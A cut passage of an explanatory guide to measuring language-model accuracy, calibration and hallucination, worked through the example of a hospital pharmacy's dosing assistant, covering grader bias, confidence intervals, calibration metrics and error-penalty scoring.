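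A model grader can recognise a correct answer even when its wording or units differ from the key's. Humanity's Last Exam used OpenAI's o3-mini as a grader, giving it the question, the response and the key's answer. The prompt instructed it to extract the response's final answer, explain any meaningful difference from the key, and output "yes" if the two matched or "no" if they didn't, allowing a small margin for numbers. It also recorded the response's stated confidence, or 100% if none was given, so a wrong answer without a percentage counted as a completely confident error.

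The prompt told the grader not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This stops the grader from replacing the experts' judgement with its own, but it also makes the grader reject correct answers whenever the key is wrong. Scale AI, which helped create the test, notes that another grading model or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number must be. The pharmacy should therefore put its tolerance, accepted units and rules for partial answers in the prompt, and use the same prompt and grading model when it compares versions of the assistant.

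In the physics audit, a model graded HLE-Physics, and fixed rules graded two other tests. The grader was at fault in only 4 of 98 rejections on HLE-Physics, compared with 88 of 130 on the other two. This is good evidence that model graders are less likely than fixed rules to reject a correct answer because of its form. The audit did not measure how often model graders accept wrong answers, because nobody reviewed the accepted answers.

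Model graders have known biases that could lead them to mark wrong answers as correct. They tend to give higher marks to longer answers and confident ones, and often to text that they wrote or that resembles their own. If the assistant and the grader are the same model, the grader may also accept the assistant's mistakes as plausible. These biases are strongest when a grader judges general quality, and have less effect when it checks a short answer, such as a dose, against a clear key. The pharmacy can test for them by rewording an answer that gives a wrong dose, making it longer or more confident, and checking whether the mark changes. It can also have another company's model mark the same answers and send the disagreements to a pharmacist.

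### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To validate a grader, pharmacists mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's marks. They then calculate how often the grader marks wrong answers as wrong and how often it marks other answers as wrong. Suppose these rates are 90% and 4%. Of the 1,000 outputs in the pharmacy's test, 100 are wrong and 900 are right or abstentions. The grader will mark about 90 of the wrong outputs and 36 of the others as wrong, for a total of 126, or 12.6%.

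In practice, the pharmacy knows the 12.6% and wants the true share of wrong answers, w. The observed share is 0.90 × w + 0.04 × (1 − w). Solving for w gives

w = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

or (12.6 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 10%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on both rates. If the 4% comes from eight mistakes in 200 answers, the real rate could easily be 2% or 6%, which would change the estimate to 12.0% or 7.9%. The detection rate matters less here, since an 80% rate instead of 90% would change the estimate to 11.3%. Both rates can also change when the assistant starts to phrase its answers differently, so the pharmacists need to mark a new sample after a major update. The formula also doesn't correct for errors in the answer key they use.

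The formula corrects the total but does not show which marks are wrong. Of the 126 answers the grader rejects, 36 are not errors, and 10 of the 874 it passes are wrong. A pharmacist should therefore read all 126 rejected answers before an engineer uses them to correct the assistant, because training on the grader's marks would penalise some correct doses.

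## Measuring how often the model is wrong

Even if pharmacists check every mark, the 100 wrong answers come from only the 1,000 questions in the test, and the pharmacy wants to know the error rate over all the questions nurses will ask. Another 1,000 questions from the same log might have produced 88 errors, or 109, so the 10% is an estimate and needs a margin of error.

### From a count to a range

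The usual margin is based on the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies between random samples. For a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.95 percentage points here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 8.1% to 11.9%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

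The usual 95% range for a model's accuracy, calculated from the standard error, is unreliable when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. A 95% range should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, but with 100 questions the usual range did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the standard error is zero and the range shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model never errs.

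Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method instead. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate w, calculates the standard error that w would produce, and keeps w if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the lowest and highest such w gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

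If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. If many hospitals ran such a test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The term "confidence" here does not refer to the model's own confidence in its answers.

The choice of method for calculating the interval hardly matters for a test this large, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual one for tests with thousands of questions. The choice matters more for subgroups, which contain fewer questions. The assistant got 40 of the 100 questions about children wrong, and the Wilson interval for that rate is 31% to 50%. The pharmacy should also state the denominator of its error rate. The 100 errors are 10.5% of the 950 answers the assistant gave, with an interval of 8.7% to 12.6%.

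By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. If the true error rate is w, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − w)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when w is about 3/n. After 300 questions without an error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

All these margins of error account only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for a grader's mistakes or for a ward whose questions differ from those in the log.

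### Related questions count for less

The formulas assume that the questions are independent, but test questions often come in groups. Suppose the pharmacy's 1,000 questions consist of five about each of 200 medicines. An assistant that has learned an outdated dose may get all five questions about that medicine wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets either all five right or all five wrong for every medicine, the test contains only 200 independent results.

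Real cases lie in between. For groups of equal size m, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 questions give as much information as about 333 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 10% error rate widens to between 7.2% and 13.7%.

Miller's clustered standard error makes this correction from the results themselves, by adding up how far the scores within each group depart from the average together. Applied to Anthropic's models, it made a large difference on some tests:

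| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error, compared with the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times as large |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times as large |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times as large |

The correction needs plenty of data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it still produced intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups produced accurate intervals at every test size.

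Many evaluators make no correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 work by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. Correct margins of error would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Several answers to the same question also form a group. Repeating questions reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers, not the error from which questions happen to be in the test. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question six times instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. In this case, asking 1,000 questions six times each gives the same precision as asking 2,250 questions once each.

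Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness from a test, unless users will get the model at that setting. For example, if a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from one-third to 100% across the questions, its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives the likelier answer, and its accuracy rises to 75%. The test would then overstate the accuracy that users get at the original setting.

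### Comparing two versions

According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes 80 errors in 1,000 answers where the old one made 100. Treating the two results as independent samples gives an improvement of 2 percentage points with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.5, so the new version might be no better.

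But both versions answered the same questions, and hard questions tend to be hard for both. The pharmacy should therefore compare them question by question:

| | New version wrong | New version not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version wrong** | 65 | 35 |
| **Old version not wrong** | 15 | 885 |

The versions agree on 950 questions, so the difference comes entirely from the other 50, of which the new version got 35 right and the old version 15. The standard error of the difference is √((0.05 − 0.02²)/1,000), or 0.70 percentage points, so the interval now runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The same answers therefore give the pharmacy good evidence of an improvement. It also has 15 new errors to read, which might be worse than the 35 that disappeared.

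Pairing narrows the interval only to the extent that the two versions get the same questions wrong. If the new version had corrected all 100 old errors and made 80 new ones, the paired interval would be about as wide as the unpaired one.

Before running a test, evaluators can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many questions it needs. To detect a true difference d 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, a test needs about 7.85 × v/d² questions, where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. The pharmacy's versions disagree less often, so about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of 2 points. Detecting 1 point at the same rate of disagreement would take about 4,000.

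### Right once, right at least once, right every time

A single accuracy figure gives the chance that one answer is right. Developers sometimes report the chance that at least one of k answers is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that all k are right is pᵏ. With 16 tries, the two are very far apart:

| Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
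|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 18.5% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 98.4% |

The chance of succeeding at least once is useful when something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that tests computer code. A nurse who sees one dose has no such test. The first column gives the nurse's risk on a single question, and the last gives the chance that the assistant answers 16 questions without an error.

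The formulas do not hold for a whole test if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose one assistant has a 90% chance of getting any question right, while another is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both score 90% on a single run. But when the pharmacy asks every question 16 times, the first is right every time on 18.5% of them and the second on 90%. The second assistant probably lacks certain facts, while the first can evidently produce the right answers but does so unreliably, so the two need different remedies.

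Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure whether a model solves elementary tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 prompts, some with pictures, that cover 20 basic abilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Suppose a model answers every prompt six times, gets each one right at least once, and gets 90% of them right all six times. It might have a 98.3% chance of success on each try on every prompt, or it might always be right on most prompts and often fail on the rest. The second explanation seems more likely, since reading a picture and recalling a simple fact are unlikely to be equally hard.

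Six tries are also too few to show that the model is reliable on any one prompt. A model that fails a prompt 1% of the time will pass all six tries 94% of the time, and six right answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. If some of the 544 prompts are slight variations of others, they provide less information than 544 independent prompts would.

LSDI's *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026) points out that the test is not an independent evaluation, because Google DeepMind promotes it. Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These questions will keep the test difficult, but a collection selected this way overstates how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

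### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked at consistency over a longer period. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy.

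The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims on the sensitive topics. Their errors were often intermittent. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives the example of Full Fact asking when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on other days they answered 2022. The correct answer was the same throughout, so the variation came from the chatbots.

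Other answers were wrong because they were out of date. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a current weekly payment to asylum seekers, a figure that had been out of date since June 2025.

When asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini wrongly answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right or out of date.

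Each chatbot gave about 1,540 answers over ten weeks, but to only 22 questions, repeated daily. Suppose a chatbot is always right on 20 of them and always wrong on two. Its error rate on these questions is 9%, but the Wilson interval for its error rate on questions in general runs from 2.5% to 28%. That interval assumes the questions are a random sample of what people ask, and Full Fact's set, which ranges from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID, was not designed as one. The study is better evidence that answers change than of how often chatbots are wrong.

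Daily testing also doesn't show why an answer changed. The cause could be an update to the model, a different web page in its search results, or random sampling. Collecting several answers on the same day would help separate random variation from the other two causes.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes the opposite design. In February 2026, Stanford researchers gave six chatbots 150 new multiple-choice questions a day for 14 days, based on that day's BBC reporting. Those 2,100 questions are much better for estimating accuracy, but asking each question on only one day can't show whether the answer changes. The pharmacy needs a large sample before release and a small fixed set to repeat every day afterwards.

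### Rare errors that could kill

An average can hide poor accuracy in one group, as it did with the children's doses. In the Stanford audit, the best chatbot scored 95.6%, but accuracy varied between languages, with the gap concentrated in Hindi. An average also gives every error the same weight, so a needlessly cautious dose and a tenfold overdose each add one to the pharmacy's total of 100.

Suppose an assistant that answers nurses' questions recommends a tenfold overdose in one answer out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 questions has a 61% chance of finding no such errors (0.9995 to the power of 1,000). If nurses ask 100,000 questions a year, the assistant will recommend about 50 such overdoses.

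The pharmacy should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors and make the test large enough to check it. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent questions with no severe errors. If one occurs, the same claim requires about 47,000 questions.

Most hospitals couldn't write that many questions, but they can focus on cases where a severe error is most likely. Suppose 2% of nurses' questions concern medicines for which a tenfold error would be fatal. If 3,000 independent questions about these medicines produce no such error, the error rate for these questions is probably below 0.1%. They would then account for at most one fatal recommendation per 50,000 questions overall.

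Some errors affect every question about a medicine, so those questions are not independent trials. If the 3,000 questions cover only 30 medicines, they may provide little more evidence about such errors than 30 independent trials would. The pharmacists should therefore cover every medicine in the high-risk group before writing many questions about any one of them.

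## Measuring whether the model's confidence can be trusted

A wrong dose is less dangerous if the assistant gives it a low confidence, because the nurse can then ring a pharmacist before acting on it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant states a percentage with each of its 950 answers and uses only three values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
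| 98% | 600 | 558 | 42 | 93.0% | 5.0 points too high |
| 80% | 250 | 212 | 38 | 84.8% | 4.8 points too low |
| 60% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80.0% | 20.0 points too low |

The assistant is overconfident when it reports 98% confidence and underconfident when it reports 60%. Worse, it gives 42 of its 100 wrong answers at 98%, its highest confidence level. If nurses phoned to check every answer below 98%, they would make 350 calls and catch 58 errors, but they would act on the other 42.

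### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |share right − stated confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means the sum over the groups. For the assistant, this gives (600 × 5.0 + 250 × 4.8 + 100 × 20.0) / 950, or about 6.5 percentage points.

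The calibration error depends on how the pharmacy groups the answers. If it put all 950 into one group, the overconfidence and underconfidence would nearly cancel out. The average stated confidence is 89.3% and 89.5% of the answers are right, so the calibration error would be 0.2 points. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) therefore also uses the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 20 points for the pharmacy's actual groups.

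Chance also adds to the error, and even a perfectly calibrated assistant would typically show an error of about 1.2 points in a test of this size. The Wilson interval for the 80% group runs from 79.8% to 88.7%, so chance could explain that group's gap, but the gaps in the other two groups are too large for chance to explain.

The Brier score does not require grouping the answers. It is the average of (c − z)² over all answers, where c is the confidence as a fraction and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A wrong answer scores 0.96 at 98% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.16 at a stated confidence of 80% and 0.20 at either 60% or 100%.

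### A calibrated model that cannot find its errors

Another version of the assistant could give the same 950 answers but state 89.5% confidence every time. Its calibration error would be zero, because 89.5% of its answers are right. But the percentage wouldn't help a nurse tell right answers from wrong ones, since it would be the same for both.

Researchers often use AUC, the measure from the pneumonia study, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

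| What the assistant states | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 80% or 60% | 6.5 points | 0.098 | 0.63 |
| 89.5% every time | 0 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| 93%, 84.8% or 80% | 0 | 0.092 | 0.63 |

Even the Brier score is slightly better for the uninformative version than for the original, because the original's badly scaled percentages hurt its score more than its partial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones helps. The last row replaces each original percentage with the share of answers given that percentage that were right. This produces the best Brier score, but the AUC stays at 0.63 because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

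Real models can give nearly every answer the same confidence rating. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More than 98% of the ratings were 100.

Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong. If all its answers are right, its calibration error is 100%, even though it never hallucinates.

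### Adjusting the percentages after training

If a model's internal probabilities are too high throughout, engineers can lower them with temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a temperature T. Random sampling uses the same division, but here it changes only the reported confidence. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of marked questions. With the scores 5, 1 and 0 from the three-dose example, a T of 2 lowers option A's probability from 97.6% to 82.1%. Option A stays first at any T, so the method never corrects a wrong answer.

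Chuan Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017, when they found that modern image classifiers were more overconfident than an older, smaller network. The method works well if a model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident, but the pharmacy's assistant is overconfident at some percentages and underconfident at others. Dividing the log-odds of its stated percentages, ln(c/(1 − c)), by a temperature T of 1.5 would bring 98% down to the correct 93%. It would also lower 80% to 72% and 60% to 57%, although the original figures were already too low.

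Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, used a more flexible method called isotonic regression. It learns from marked answers how to correct each stated percentage, requiring only that a higher stated percentage never receives a lower corrected one. They tried it on five models answering SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models' calibration errors fell from between 61 and 89 points to between 1.5 and 6.

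Such a correction works only if the marked questions resemble the ones the assistant gets in practice. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that such methods add calibration from outside and leave the model itself uncalibrated. That matters to the pharmacy mainly when its questions change, for example when a new ward starts using the assistant. The pharmacy also needs to test the correction on different questions from those it used to fit it.

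### How training on feedback changes calibration

Pretraining pushes a model toward probabilities that match how often each token occurs. Suppose the next token in a certain context is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability p, its average loss is −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 70%.

Reinforcement learning often bases the reward only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that answer A is right in 70% of cases and answer B in the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 100%. Unless something else in the training counteracts this, the model learns to answer A every time, and its internal probability no longer reflects the 30% of cases in which A is wrong.

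This is a plausible reason why OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Other models have had the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 work by He and colleagues on how instruction tuning and feedback training can degrade the calibration of multiple-choice probabilities. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of questions that models should decline to answer. Training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining on these questions.

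Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in the sense their theorems use, because it declines to answer some questions where the training text gives an answer. When it does answer, the confidence percentages it states can still be accurate.

A model's internal probabilities can still be informative after feedback training. Kumaran tested four instruction-tuned models that answered without writing out their reasoning. After temperature scaling, the AUC of their internal probabilities was between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. If engineers can see such a model's internal probabilities, these are usually a better guide than its stated confidence to which answers are right.

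### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes the internal probability harder to use as a measure of confidence. The reasoning may already have settled the answer, such as a dose, before the model states it. The model can then assign that answer a high probability even if the reasoning went wrong several steps earlier. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the internal probability did in four of seven comparisons.

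How far to trust the stated percentage depends heavily on the questions. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1, share right | DeepSeek-R1, calibration error | Calibration error, all 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam, multiple choice) | 92.1% | 2.6 points | 2.6–14.2 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 29.9% | 52.7 points | 49.0–84.2 points |

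A model's habit of stating high percentages does little harm on an exam it nearly always gets right, but is very misleading on obscure facts. So the pharmacy can't infer from a good result on medical exams that the assistant's percentages are reliable for rarely used medicines. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar contrast within one small reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, whose calibration error before retraining was 17.8 points on the researchers' main kind of factual question and 54.2 points on other kinds.

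Calibration errors were even larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues report errors above 70% for most models on its leaderboard in mid-2025, although mistakes in the answer key inflated these figures. Newer models have since replaced nearly all those in these studies, so the results are a reason to test a current model's calibration, but they don't predict it.

Kumaran's main experiment tested what the stated percentage measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again, with its reasoning, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUC was 0.16.

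This result could also occur if the model's confidence were only an estimate of its chance of being right, and the model abstained whenever that confidence fell below some level. Kumaran tested this explanation on the models that did not reason, by removing from their ratings everything that the internal probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of the rating therefore seems to reflect the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain, separately from the evidence for the answer. The same kind of test is weaker for reasoning models, because their internal probability captures less of that evidence.

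The timing of the model's rating also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it are different quantities. Suppose the assistant works out a certain dose correctly in seven runs out of ten. Before it starts, the right confidence is 70%. Afterwards, it has a specific answer and chain of steps to judge, and an ideal rating would be high in the seven correct runs and low in the three wrong ones. A nurse needs a rating of the specific answer, so the pharmacy should ask for the percentage after the assistant has answered.

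The wording of the request also affects overconfidence. Wu and colleagues asked each of five models for three candidate answers, with a confidence percentage for each, and kept the answer with the highest percentage. This reduced overconfidence in all five without much change in accuracy, and it took only one request per question.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model whose confidence percentages are accurate may still answer when it should abstain, because most tests score only accuracy, and a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant had guessed on the 50 questions it declined and got one in five right. Its accuracy would rise from 85% to 86%, but its errors would rise from 100 to 140.

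OpenAI's web article on the research compares two of its older models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, though it makes nearly three times as many errors. Its lead did not reflect more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models with instructions to make their best guess because only right answers would count. GPT-5-mini then answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

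"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, a model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors might earn a 5 or 6.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

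The old remedy, familiar from school and university exams, is to take points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means p must be greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms with p gives p × (1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if p is above the correctness threshold

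t = L/(1 + L).

The pharmacy can also start from the threshold and calculate the penalty, L = t/(1 − t). Its assistant, with 850 right answers and 100 wrong ones, would score as follows:

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold t | Assistant's total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 850 |
| 1 | 50% | 750 |
| 3 | 75% | 550 |
| 9 | 90% | −50 |

With a penalty of 9, the assistant scores worse than a program that always says "I don't know". It would do better to answer only when its confidence is 98%, which would earn 558 − 42 × 9 = 180 points. Calibration error leads to a wrong decision when the threshold for answering lies between the stated confidence and the true one. With a penalty of 19, the threshold is 95%, the stated confidence is 98% and the true one is 93%, so following the stated confidence would lose 240 points (558 − 42 × 19).

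Since different users need different confidence thresholds, Wu and colleagues average the score over all of them. If the model answers whenever its confidence c is above the threshold t, a right answer scores c on average and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer scores −0.32 at 60% confidence and −2.93 at 98%. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same calibration error, about 68 and 69 points, but Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and the Mistral model scored −1.26, because Llama 3.3 stated nearly 100% confidence for many more of its wrong answers.

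Recalibration can achieve little on this score when a model knows few of the answers. Isotonic regression cut GPT-4o-mini's calibration error on SimpleQA from 89 to 4 points and raised its score from −3.86 to 0.001, but the model would have scored 0 by declining every question. It gets about 9% of these questions right, so its corrected percentages were well calibrated but almost never high enough to justify an answer.

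### Telling the model how wrong answers count

Most tests of models apply penalties without mentioning them, unlike exams, where candidates know the marking rules. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rules in the question, for example by offering 75% credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a credit of t for abstaining has the same effect on a model's best strategy as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

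Their experiment in *Nature* tested whether scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. In February 2026 they put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models of the time. With the safeguard on, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program gave the first answer; otherwise, it said "I don't know". Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it:

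| Model | Rules unstated, L = 0 | Rules unstated, L = 1 | Rules stated, L = 0 | Rules stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

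With L = 0, the score is accuracy. When the rules were unstated, the safeguard lowered accuracy for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 10 points, but its errors also fell, from about 28% of questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

When the rules were stated, the safeguard raised every score, but the improvement from 0.71 to 0.73 is not a like-for-like comparison. A model should never abstain when errors carry no penalty, so in that column the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers. The L = 1 columns all use the same abstaining check, which raised the scores whether or not the model knew the rules, so the penalty alone was enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. Knowing about the penalty also raised all four models' scores at L = 1. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

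Even when given the rules, the models did not abstain often enough. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for a birthday "if you know", and it gave a different wrong date each time.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated rules are closer to real use, because users rarely tell a model how sure it must be. The pharmacy can do so because it writes the instructions that accompany every nurse's question. It can state a confidence threshold there and run its 1,000 test questions with the same instructions.

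### AA-Omniscience

Some public tests now penalise errors. In Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, models answer difficult factual questions without web search or other tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and how a grading model then marks each answer right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The two main measures are

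net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The net score is equivalent to an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. Its denominator leaves out the right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it fails to give the right one. The pharmacy's assistant failed to give the right answer to 150 questions and gave a wrong answer to 100 of them, so its hallucination rate is 67%, although only 10.5% of all the answers it gave were wrong.

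In Artificial Analysis's results from autumn 2026, a different model led on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The best net score has risen quickly, from 4.8 in 2025 to 54 now. In 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. The rise understates the improvement, because the current version of the test omits questions that had become too easy. Models have also become better at abstaining when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher.

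A low hallucination rate can also come from declining nearly everything. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the very small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. Two invented models with 1,000 questions each show how the measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 400 |
| Wrong | 160 | 66 |
| Not attempted | 160 | 534 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% (160 of 320) | 11% (66 of 600) |
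| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 19% | 14% |
| Net score | 52 | 33.4 |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, but Model A has the higher net score because it gives 280 more right answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, how likely one more guess must be to be right before it raises a model's index depends on the model's record. The guess would need to be about 88% likely to be right for Model A, but about 48% for Model B. The threshold is higher for Model A because its hallucination rate is calculated over fewer questions, so each further error raises that rate more.

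A hospital can choose between the two models more directly by setting its own error penalty, L. Model A gives 280 more right answers and 94 more wrong ones than Model B, so it scores higher when L is below 280/94, or about 3. Model B scores higher when L is above that. With a penalty of 9, Model A scores −760 and Model B scores −194. Both scores are negative, so the hospital would be better off using neither model.

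## Flagging doubtful answers when the right answer is unknown

When a nurse asks the assistant a new question, there is no answer key to check the reply against, and the assistant's stated confidence may not help. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's on-device language model, found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. A classifier that used only what a user can see of an answer identified confident errors no better than chance.

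When engineers don't have the right answer to compare against, they look for other signs that an answer may be wrong. They can check the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, ask the same question several times, examine the values the model computes internally as it writes, or consult a different model. A detector is a program that turns such a signal into a doubt score for each answer.

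### How researchers score a detector

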